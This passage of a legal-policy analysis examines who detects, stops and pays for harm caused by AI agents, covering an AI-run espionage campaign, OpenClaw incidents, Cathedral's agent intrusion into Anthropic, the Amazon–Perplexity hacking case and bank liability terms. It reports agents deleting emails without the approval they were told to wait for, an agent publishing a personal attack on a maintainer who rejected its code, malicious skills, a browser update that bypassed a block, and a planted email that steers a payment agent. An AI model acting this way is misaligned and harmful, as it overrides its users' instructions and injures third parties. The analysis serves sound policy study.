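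If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have seen none of this and could not have warned the targets. Each target would have had to find the intrusion alone, and like Hugging Face, it might not have known what kind of model was involved. If the hackers had rented computing power to run the model, the host could at least have closed their account, but probably only after a victim or the police had traced the attack to the host.

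Even with Claude, closing the accounts stopped the hackers only until they opened new ones or changed models. Anthropic identified a group rather than individuals, and a victim would have little hope of collecting damages from a foreign intelligence operation, so the breached organisations bore their own losses. The campaign is good evidence that monitoring by model providers can work, but it became public only because the hackers chose a model whose provider monitored its use.

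### OpenClaw and its many owners

The programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. People install it themselves and choose which model it uses. No company runs every copy, so its incidents are separate events involving different owners.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them without asking. She noticed immediately but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. She explained that her inbox was so large that the software had shortened its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. Yue, the deployer, noticed the problem, was able to stop the agent and bore the loss, as advocates of deployer responsibility would hope. But a fixed check in the framework would have protected the emails without her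 having to intervene.

The same month, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then published an article attacking his character. Shambaugh noticed quickly, but he couldn't switch the agent off and didn't know who owned it.

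The owner eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The agent had kept running for six days after the article appeared. The owner had switched among models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Monitoring like Anthropic's would have covered only part of its work. Shambaugh bore the damage to his reputation and had nobody he could name in a lawsuit.

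Other harm came through tools. OpenClaw users can download add-ons, called skills, from a public collection named ClawHub. In February the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, most of them from a single campaign to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The maintainers added a way for users to report suspicious skills, then arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check them. So although nobody controls OpenClaw as a whole, its maintainers did control ClawHub, which distributed many of its tools. They could remove a skill from ClawHub, but not from the computers of people who had already installed it.

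The maintainers had less power over the framework itself. In January they fixed a flaw that could let a malicious web page take control of a user's agent, but owners had to install the new version. Some cloud hosts sold ready-made installations, and DigitalOcean's had tighter security settings than the standard version, but these protected only the customers who rented from DigitalOcean.

Model providers acted mostly for commercial reasons. In April, Anthropic stopped letting customers use OpenClaw under its fixed-price subscriptions because the agents used so much computing power. Customers could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they paid by usage, or they could choose another model. OpenAI hired Steinberger, who said an independent foundation would look after the project.

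Authorities mainly addressed the people who installed OpenClaw. China's industry ministry warned in February about badly configured copies, and Chinese officials later told state companies and banks not to install it on office computers. The Dutch data protection authority advised people not to use it on systems that held sensitive data. A bank will usually follow such advice, but someone who sets up an anonymous agent as an experiment has much less reason to. No authority could recall the copies already downloaded.

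### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic was the target of an intrusion by AI agents. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to the security news site eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that had exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

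Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for security flaws within set limits. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research. The companies could disagree about the risk even if they largely agreed on what the agents reached. Anthropic kept its model weights safe, and those matter most to people worried about dangerous AI. But a criminal could use salary records and internal messages to write very convincing emails to Anthropic's staff, and perhaps get further than the agents did.

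The dispute over the rules matters legally because permission separates a security test from a crime. A company that invites testing can set conditions, and researchers who break them may lose their legal protection. A model provider would also find this kind of work hard to police, because Cathedral was a real security company looking for weaknesses, and the spies had pretended to be the same when they used Claude.

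Nobody had to trace these agents, because their owner announced what they had done. The 12-hour figure measures how quickly the agents got in, not how quickly Anthropic would have caught an intruder who kept quiet. Cathedral could have stopped its agents at any time, and Anthropic could close their access. The supplier of the outside software could repair any flaw in its own product, so a duty on that supplier might have prevented the intrusion whichever model the agents used.

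### The four cases compared

| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Espionage campaign | OpenClaw | Cathedral and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected it? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, as model provider | Yue and Shambaugh; Koi Security for malicious skills | Cathedral reported its own agents' intrusion |
| How long did it take? | Hugging Face cut access after about 2.5 days; OpenAI made the link on 20 July, 9 days after the breach | Start date not public; about 10 days from detection to the end of the investigation | Almost at once for the emails; quickly for the article; unclear for the skills | Entry took under 12 hours; no known time for independent detection |
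| Who could stop it? | OpenAI; Hugging Face only on its own systems | Anthropic, until the hackers changed accounts or models | Each owner; maintainers could remove skills from ClawHub | Cathedral; Anthropic on its own systems |
| Who could be identified? | OpenAI, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face | A state-backed group, but no named individuals | Yue was known; MJ Rathbun's owner stayed anonymous | Cathedral, immediately |
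| Who bore the loss? | Hugging Face, with some costs for OpenAI | The breached organisations | Yue, Shambaugh and users who installed malicious skills | Anthropic and customers whose details were exposed |

Payment controls like those Denton proposes would have done little in any of these cases. The agents caused harm through exposed credentials, software flaws or access their owners had given them, and none needed to send a large payment.

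Sharing evidence faster would have helped more, at least in the first case. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, while OpenAI's systems held credentials that the agents had taken from Hugging Face. The two companies were what Tuch calls interdependent gatekeepers, each with part of the evidence. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only about its own data, and the companies took another three days to discover that they were investigating the same agents.

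## Websites and banks that shut out customers' agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had nobody's permission, but many other agents have the customer's. The customer gives an agent access to an account and asks it to shop or pay bills, and the company that runs the account objects. Amazon took such a dispute to court in November 2025. A year later, several of the largest US banks were blocking customers' agents or changing their terms so that customers would bear the losses. The law on these disputes determines how far a receiving platform can refuse an agent, and who bears the losses if it lets one in.

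### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. A customer who has logged in to Amazon can ask it to find and buy a pack of batteries. According to a court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. Only the browser on the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon.

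Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. It alleged that when it put up a technical block in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day that bypassed the block. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself, as a food delivery app does when it places an order with a restaurant. Perplexity refused, arguing that an agent working for a customer has the same permission as the customer to be on the site.

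Perplexity's argument is somewhat persuasive, because shops don't normally ask whether a friend helped a customer choose. But a label would also have let Amazon turn the agent away, and the dispute was really about whether Amazon could do that. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

### Who "accesses" a website

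Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or by going beyond the access allowed. Amazon therefore had to show both that Perplexity had accessed its computers and that Perplexity lacked authorisation.

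Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked it, but Power carried on from other internet addresses. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, summarises the decision as holding that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised access. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and turns up with a shotgun at the bank, which can refuse to let that person in despite the friend's permission.

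Judge Maxine Chesney applied this precedent to Comet on 9 March 2026. Jones Day reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, because Perplexity had continued after Amazon's letter and had sent private user data to its own servers. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

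On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. SCC Online (2026), a legal news service, reports that the panel concluded the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The technical reason is that the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* The California claim failed for the same reasons, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In September the court refused to reconsider.

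The ruling left *Power Ventures* in place because a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel normally can't overrule an earlier one. The two decisions are compatible because they concern different parts of the statute. *Power Ventures* was about authorisation, and Power's own computers had connected to Facebook. The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the court in Amazon's case looked at whose technology accesses the site rather than whether Perplexity had authorisation. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, there was no access for Amazon to revoke by letter.

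That is a small difference for a company in Amazon's position. Perplexity still receives screenshots of Amazon customers' account pages, and its servers still determine how the Assistant moves through the site, so the Assistant is more than a simple tool.

The best argument for the court's reading is that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also a criminal law. If guiding someone's browser counted as access, a website could expose the maker of a screen reader for blind people to prosecution just by sending a letter. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation. It makes sense to be cautious about extending a hacking law to a commercial dispute over who may help a customer shop.

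The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to consider how these laws apply to agents. Courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow its ruling. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, for which Amazon had to show it was likely to win. The case has gone back to the lower court, where new evidence about how Comet works could still matter.

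### What Amazon can still do

The ruling doesn't give Comet a right to enter Amazon's site. Amazon can still block Comet if it recognises the browser, ask for a code from the customer's phone at checkout, or close an account. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give developers some protection, but that protection is against a legal claim and doesn't extend to technical barriers.

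Amazon could also rely on its contract with customers, by adding a term to its conditions of use that forbids them to shop through unidentified agents. It could enforce that term by suing customers, which shops are reluctant to do, or by closing their accounts, which is easier but loses their business. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts, but it would have to prove that Perplexity did so intentionally and caused a loss.

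An older claim, trespass to another's property, is less promising. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted emails are trespass only if they damage a computer or interfere with its working. An agent that loads a few product pages probably does neither.

If, as the Ninth Circuit reasoned, the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could write to the user and withdraw permission to enter through an agent. A user who carried on might then be in the same position as Power after Facebook's letter. Breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the hacking law, as the court held in *Power Ventures*, and a customer is very unlikely to be prosecuted for ordering batteries through an agent. Still, the ruling moves some of the legal exposure from a company with lawyers to its customers.

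Most shops' ability to refuse an agent now depends mainly on recognising it, which is difficult when the agent looks like an ordinary browser, as Comet does. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would help shops more than another hacking lawsuit would, but agent makers would have little reason to welcome it if shops used the identification mainly to keep agents out.

### Agents that run on the provider's own servers

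Some shopping agents run outside the customer's browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, can operate a browser on OpenAI's own computers, which then connect to the shop. This is much closer to what Power did. A shop that sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter would have a better argument than Amazon had against Perplexity, even if the customer gave both agents the same instruction and received the same product.

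The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the Ninth Circuit ruled on the facts before it. Several common arrangements differ from those facts. If a customer rents a server from a cloud host and runs an open-source agent there, the customer is presumably the one accessing the shop, since the host only supplies the machine. It is less clear who accesses the shop when the agent's maker rents the server on the customer's behalf. The opinion also describes the Assistant as relying on direction from the user, which fits less well when an agent works for weeks and decides for itself which shops to visit.

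Developers who want to avoid lawsuits now have a reason to run the browser on the customer's computer, though this may not be the safer design. A provider can keep a browser in its own data centre apart from the customer's files and other accounts, and can switch it off. A browser on the customer's computer may already be logged in to their email and bank.

### Banks begin to block agents

The banks' objections became public in the autumn of 2026, as personal agents such as Meta's Muse grew more popular. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). In October, banks found agents entering customers' accounts, and sometimes trying to make transactions, in breach of the banks' policies (Tom's Hardware, *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent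 activity*).

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes restrictions at three banks. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from customers' accounts. Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, although customers could still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised. It also wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account.

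These restrictions are a private version of the controls Denton proposed for payment systems. The banks needed no new law to impose them, which shows how quickly a receiving platform can act. But each bank chose its own rules and could do so partly in its own interest.

### What the new terms say about losses

Banks cannot block an agent they mistake for the customer, so they also changed their contracts. These contracts differ in how much risk they place on the customer.

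Citi (2026) added a section to its online agreement in November that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer shares a password with one anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as "authorized by You", including mistakes, misunderstood instructions and actions beyond the authority the customer gave. If the password leaks from the agent to somebody else, Citi will treat that person's actions as authorised too. The bank also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent followed its instructions.

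Citi defines agents broadly enough to cover software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" on a customer's behalf. Read literally, that could include a password manager or a simple budgeting program, neither of which makes decisions on its own.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises milder terms, in force since 24 November. Requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", the customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank may restrict or block some tools. These terms largely extend to software the rules the bank already applied to people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who let another person use an account was responsible for that person's transactions, including unwanted ones, unless the law provided otherwise.

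PNC bars customers from giving someone else their password to use Zelle, a service for sending money between people, except in situations such as legal guardianship. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), an article on a business innovation blog, reports that PNC and Citizens, like Citi, now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts.

Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, which take effect on 14 January 2027, set the strictest limits on access. Customers may use agents only through a connection method that Truist has approved in writing, and it has approved none. Truist is more careful than Citi about losses. It may treat an agent's instructions as the customer's only "subject to applicable law" and until the customer changes the password or tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

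| Bank | Outside agents' access | Responsibility for what an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Warns against it; may block it without notice | Customer, including for errors and leaked passwords |
| Wells Fargo | Permits it, but may block some tools | Bank may treat requests as the customer's own |
| Truist, from January 2027 | Only by an approved method, with none approved yet | Customer, subject to law, until the customer withdraws permission |

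### When a transfer is unauthorised

The phrase "subject to applicable law" matters because federal law limits how much a bank can make a consumer pay for unauthorised transfers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers electronic payments from personal accounts, and Regulation E sets out the details. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

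A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500. If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the consumer's liability is unlimited for later transfers that a report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a bank card, doesn't raise these limits. The bank has to investigate, and to hold the consumer liable, it has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

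The protection is weaker when a consumer has willingly given someone the means of access to an account. Transfers by that person don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, in which case the consumer bears the whole loss. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents large retail banks, has warned that consumers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly.

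The exception may not cover software. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could reply that the consumer gave the password to an organisation, the company that runs the agent. If the agent runs on the consumer's own computer, the bank could argue instead that the consumer initiated the transfer using a tool. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in much the same way about Comet. Its ruling concerned a different statute and doesn't settle the question, but a bank's lawyers would cite it.

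Either argument would probably leave the consumer responsible if an agent misread an instruction and paid the electricity bill twice. The case is different if thieves steal a customer's password from the company that runs her agent and use it to take $8,000. She gave the password to the company, not to the thieves, and they had no authority to use it. If she reports the theft promptly, Regulation E should limit her loss to $50 and leave the bank to bear the other $7,950. But Citi's agreement would treat the whole $8,000 as a payment she had authorised.

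### Whether a contract can reduce these rights

For a consumer account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act should prevail over a conflicting contract, because it forbids any agreement that waives a right it gives to consumers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, addressed a very similar clause in 2021. Its guidance said that a bank could not rely on a contract that took away consumers' protection if they shared account information with a third party.

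Citi's clause on leaked passwords therefore looks unenforceable against consumers wherever Regulation E would count the transfer as unauthorised. Its refusal to investigate also looks unenforceable if the consumer reports an error that the law requires the bank to investigate. Citi makes an exception for applicable law, but attaches it to the sentence about an agent's errors and excesses, where the consumer's legal position is weakest.

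An unenforceable clause can still deter customers from filing claims. Someone who has just lost $8,000 may read the agreement and conclude that the bank owes nothing. Challenging a bank's refusal to pay is also difficult. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement, for example, requires private arbitration for most disputes and waives customers' right to join a class action. Few people would pay a lawyer to argue a question of federal law over one payment, so regulators are more likely than customers to challenge the terms.

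### The banks' reasons and the objections

Banks have a reasonable complaint that they may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, explains. If a customer says she told her agent to spend $100 and it spent $1,000, the bank has only her word and perhaps a log from the company that made the agent. Banks neither choose nor test this software, yet the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that they could end up underwriting the risk that agents get transactions wrong.

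Letting an agent into an account also carries practical risks. A password usually gives access to everything in the account, so a customer who wants an agent to check a balance may also give it the power to empty the account. Bank of America is working with the makers of agents to avoid leaving customers unable to trace money that an agent has moved. Blocking agents until better connections exist is a defensible response to that problem.

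But banks also profit from customers who don't move their money. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could shift idle deposits into products with higher returns. A hypothetical saver with $20,000 in an account paying 0.1% would earn $780 more a year if an agent moved the money to one paying 4%, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. A restriction that protects customers from fraud may therefore also protect the bank from competition, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose matters more.

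The main objection to the new terms is that the customer bears the loss from a wrong transfer, even though the bank decides whether to admit an agent, has the payment history and can refuse a suspicious transfer. This is reasonable when the customer chose a careless agent, under the theory that losses should fall on whoever could have prevented them at the lowest cost (the "least-cost avoider"). It is much harder to justify when a thief uses a leaked password from another country, because the bank's fraud systems exist to detect that kind of access.

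The terms may also discourage customers from admitting that they used an agent, because the admission gives the bank a reason to reject their claim. If they stay silent, the bank loses information that could have helped it recognise the next theft.

A bank that tries to detect and block agents could mistakenly shut out customers who don't use one. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026), published before the new terms appeared, lists a similar error, legitimate transactions flagged as fraud, among the harms of automated finance.

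Consumers may have a stronger legal claim to see their data through an AI agent than to pay through one. A 2010 federal law gives consumers a right to their own account information, and defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. Congress presumably had human agents in mind, and in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reopened the question of who counts as a representative. Even if the bureau decides that AI agents count, the law would cover only access to information, which is roughly what Citi allows with its read-only access.

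### Regulators look at the terms

Officials were asking about these losses before the banks changed their agreements. In June 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, raised the legal uncertainty over payments that go wrong because of an agent (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Bank Policy Institute*, 2026). Two days later Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial regulator, pointed to gaps in liability and consumer protection, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business association.

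PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were now examining how banks assign liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was considering whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.

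According to the law firm Orrick (2026), California had already launched a consumer agency in July under Rohit Chopra, the former head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In August, Chopra announced that the agency would investigate whether businesses were using AI in ways that undermined long-standing consumer protections. The bank terms raise a similar question, because a contract could weaken those protections even if the bank itself used no AI.

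State officials have limited power over the biggest banks. Citi, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America operate mainly through national banks, and federal law leaves most supervision of those banks to a federal regulator. A state attorney general can still sue a national bank to enforce state laws that federal law doesn't displace. California could therefore challenge a clause as unfair or misleading, but would find it harder to inspect how a bank handles each customer's claim. Public pressure may be enough to get a bank to change its agreement, since adding Truist's phrase "subject to applicable law" would cost almost nothing.

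### The invoice paid from a personal account

Suppose a homeowner, instead of the small firm, asks an agent to pay a roofer $8,000 from her personal account. The thief's email gives a new account number, and the agent sends the money there.

She would probably lose the $8,000. She could argue that the thief initiated the payment, because his planted text took control of her agent. The commentary on Regulation E helps her a little, since it counts a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. But this thief never had her password. Her agent used it to do roughly what she had asked, which was to pay the roofer. If she had believed the email and made the payment herself, a US bank would normally have called it authorised, whereas Britain makes payment firms reimburse many people deceived in this way.

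The result changes if the email gets the agent to reveal her password and the thief then makes the payment. Regulation E should then limit her loss to $50 if she reports it quickly, whatever Citi's agreement says. In both cases a planted email tricked her agent and the thief got $8,000, so it makes little sense for her loss to depend on which instruction the thief wrote.

The method of payment can also affect a customer's protection. Banks treat wire transfers, which are common for large sums, as outside Regulation E, although New York's attorney general has challenged that view in a lawsuit against Citi. A homeowner whose agent chose a wire because it was faster could lose her protection without knowing there was a choice.

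The ruling on Comet would not help her much. If her agent worked through the browser on her own computer, her bank would struggle to sue the agent's maker for hacking, but it could still block the agent. A successful block would have stopped the agent from making the payment, though she might then have made it herself in response to the same email.

### The invoice paid from a business account

The small firm has even less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The firm's payments fall instead under state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial payments. Under these laws, a payment order counts as the firm's own if the person who sent it had authority to bind the firm. The owner gave the agent access to the account and told it to pay the invoice, so the bank would have a strong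 argument that the order was authorised.

Even an order that nobody at the firm authorised can bind the firm if it and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The firm can avoid this only by proving that the thief did not get in through its own staff or systems, which would be difficult after a password had leaked from its agent. Under Citi's agreement, customers accept that the bank's procedures are commercially reasonable, and business customers also accept responsibility for unauthorised access by third parties who use their passwords.

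Another of Citi's terms covers a situation almost identical to the invoice fraud, in which the agent's order gave the supplier's name and the thief's account number. Under this term, when a payment order gives both a name and an account number, the receiving bank may rely on the number alone, even if the account belongs to someone else. Article 4A generally allows this when the bank doesn't know that the two conflict, so American law gives it little reason to compare them.

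A bank that barred agents altogether would have stopped the agent from making this payment. Under Truist's business terms, for example, the agent could prepare the payment, but the owner would have to log in and send it. The owner was expecting the bill and might well send the payment. Truist's new terms also don't change its existing connections to accounting software. An agent working inside that software might still reach the bank, and the bank might not be able to tell it from the firm's bookkeeper.

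## What rules for payment firms and phone companies show, and where the comparison fails

British banks have more reason than American banks to stop a payment to a thief because, since October 2024, they have had to share the cost of refunding many victims. Other rules have made payment firms and phone companies responsible for their customers' wrongdoing. The results of all these rules are some of the best evidence on how similar rules might work for AI agents.

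None of these rules was tested against a control group, and some coincided with other changes. How well the results apply to AI agents depends on whether the intermediary can recognise the unlawful act, whether the wrongdoer can easily switch to another intermediary, and whether anyone bears a loss when the intermediary blocks something lawful. The first two factors overlap with Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper.

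### Closing the accounts behind spam

Around 2010, much spam email advertised counterfeit drugs, software and watches, which people bought by card. In a study published in 2011, computer scientist Damon McCoy and his colleagues tried to find the weakest link in this business by buying the goods. They attempted 120 purchases and identified the seller's bank in 76 cases. Those 76 cases involved only 13 banks, and three of them handled payment for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods studied.

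Web address sales were also concentrated, with a single registrar (a company that sells web addresses) supplying almost 40% of the advertised addresses. But a seller could replace an address within minutes for a few dollars or less, whereas a new account for card payments took at least five days and often weeks. Sellers of risky goods also commonly had to leave 10% of their revenue with the bank for three to six months, and could lose it if the bank closed the account. A large market share therefore doesn't make a company a good chokepoint if its customers can leave cheaply, as many customers of AI model providers can.

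McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when trademark owners began to target those accounts. The owners made test purchases, traced the seller's bank and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. Almost every account the owners complained about disappeared within 30 days. The researchers placed 429 successful orders of their own with 40 sales networks over two years. When an account fell out of use, they recorded where the next payment went.

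| Next purchase after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks but barely raised the share that stopped taking payments. The effect was larger for counterfeit software. No later purchase succeeded for 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. One software maker had pursued every seller and every new account the sellers opened, and by late 2011 they were announcing closures on Russian-language forums. Drug companies complained less systematically, and most online pharmacies survived. The complaints may not be the only cause of this difference, because Visa also tightened its rules in 2011 and a Latvian bank that software sellers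 used had collapsed.

The surviving sellers adapted. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category code, such as groceries, rose from about 10% to nearly 70%. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Two others stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Sellers also tried to screen out investigators by telephoning buyers or demanding identity documents, and by 2016 processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016). Screening also drove away real customers. One marketer said only about 10% of orders were going through after a pharmacy began asking for photo identification.

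Customers' habits also helped make account closures effective. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examined the leaked records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service moved to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to follow. An unfamiliar payment process might not deter an AI agent, which can work through it in seconds, so closing accounts could be less effective when the buyers are agents.

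A wrongly accused seller had some protection, because its bank could investigate the complaint and contest it (Krebs on Security, 2012). But a bank that accepted the complaint had to prevent more sales of that kind or face escalating fines, and dropping a small customer may often have been cheaper than defending it.

These results apply well to banks and card networks when criminals use agents to sell things to the public, because an investigator can still buy something and see who receives the money. Invoice fraud offers no such purchase to make, but investigators could set up decoy inboxes, collect the account numbers in fraudulent invoices and report them to the banks that hold the accounts. Thieves would then keep losing their bank accounts, which are the hardest part of the operation to replace.

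### The gambling law and the bets it blocked

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 required American payment firms to adopt procedures for blocking payments to illegal gambling sites. Congress left the definition of illegal gambling to existing federal and state law, so a bet could be legal in one state and illegal in another. A bank couldn't tell from a card payment whether the bet was legal. It could see only the category code for gambling, and many banks declined every payment with that code.

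PartyGaming, a large poker company listed on the London stock exchange, left the American market as soon as the law passed. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and grew. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and a third company with disguising gamblers' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops. The prosecutors also alleged that a small bank in Utah had agreed to process payments in return for an investment. The payment rule was enough to remove PartyGaming, which had the most to lose from breaking the law, but it took a criminal case to remove the others.

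Banks also blocked payments for lawful gambling. New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, but about a year later its regulator reported that banks were approving only about 73% of Visa payments to them and 44% of Mastercard payments. Congress had anticipated this problem and told regulators to ensure that banks didn't block lawful bets. But the Act also protects a payment firm from liability if it blocks a payment that it reasonably believes to be illegal, and sets no penalty for refusing a lawful one. The card networks later created a separate code for licensed online gambling, which helped banks distinguish lawful bets from illegal ones.

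For agents, the gambling law is mainly a warning about how to word a bank's duty. Visa's and Mastercard's new schemes let a card's issuer see that an agent is paying. If a law told banks to block "unsafe" agent payments and protected them from complaints, the cheapest way to comply would be to decline every payment identified as coming from an agent. A narrower rule, such as a duty to hold an agent's first payment to a new account, would do less damage.

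### Why Operation Choke Point is a poor test

Operation Choke Point relied on investigations as well as informal pressure on banks. The US Justice Department sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors under a 1989 law on fraud affecting banks. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina settled the department's case against it for $1.2 million. The case concerned conduct the bank could recognise, because customers were reversing an unusually high share of the payments it processed.

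Meanwhile, guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a banking regulator, listed ammunition sellers and coin dealers as high-risk businesses, alongside Ponzi schemes. A bank could avoid trouble by dropping all customers in those businesses. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general later found that the agency had played little part in the operation, although the list had given the impression of official disapproval. Broughel describes a later episode in which the FDIC sent letters urging banks to pause services for cryptocurrency clients.

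We can't tell from the operation whether a rule for payment firms reduces harm, so it should be dropped from the comparison. It had no published rule and no defined offence to count before and after, and nobody has reliably counted the lawful businesses that lost their accounts. It is still relevant to procedure, because if an examiner privately called agents "high risk", a bank might turn their owners away, and the owners would have no official decision to appeal against.

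### Britain makes both banks pay

The British rule covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. Under an earlier voluntary code, the victim's bank often refunded the money, but the bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing. Now the victim's bank must normally repay the money within five business days and can recover half from the receiving bank. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 a claim.

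Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that monthly losses were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%.

The best evidence that the rule caused some of this fall comes from the receiving firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't improve at all. The rule gave the worst firms the most to gain from closing criminals' accounts. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and Frontier had no firms outside the rule to compare them with.

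The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), objects that this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Its figures count each case when a bank closes the claim, so they include frauds from before the rule. They also include international and business payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier counts each fraud when the victim pays. To compare the two periods fairly, it included only frauds reported within six months, which leaves out many investment and romance scams. This omission matters less for invoice fraud, because a supplier who hasn't received $8,000 will soon ask for it.

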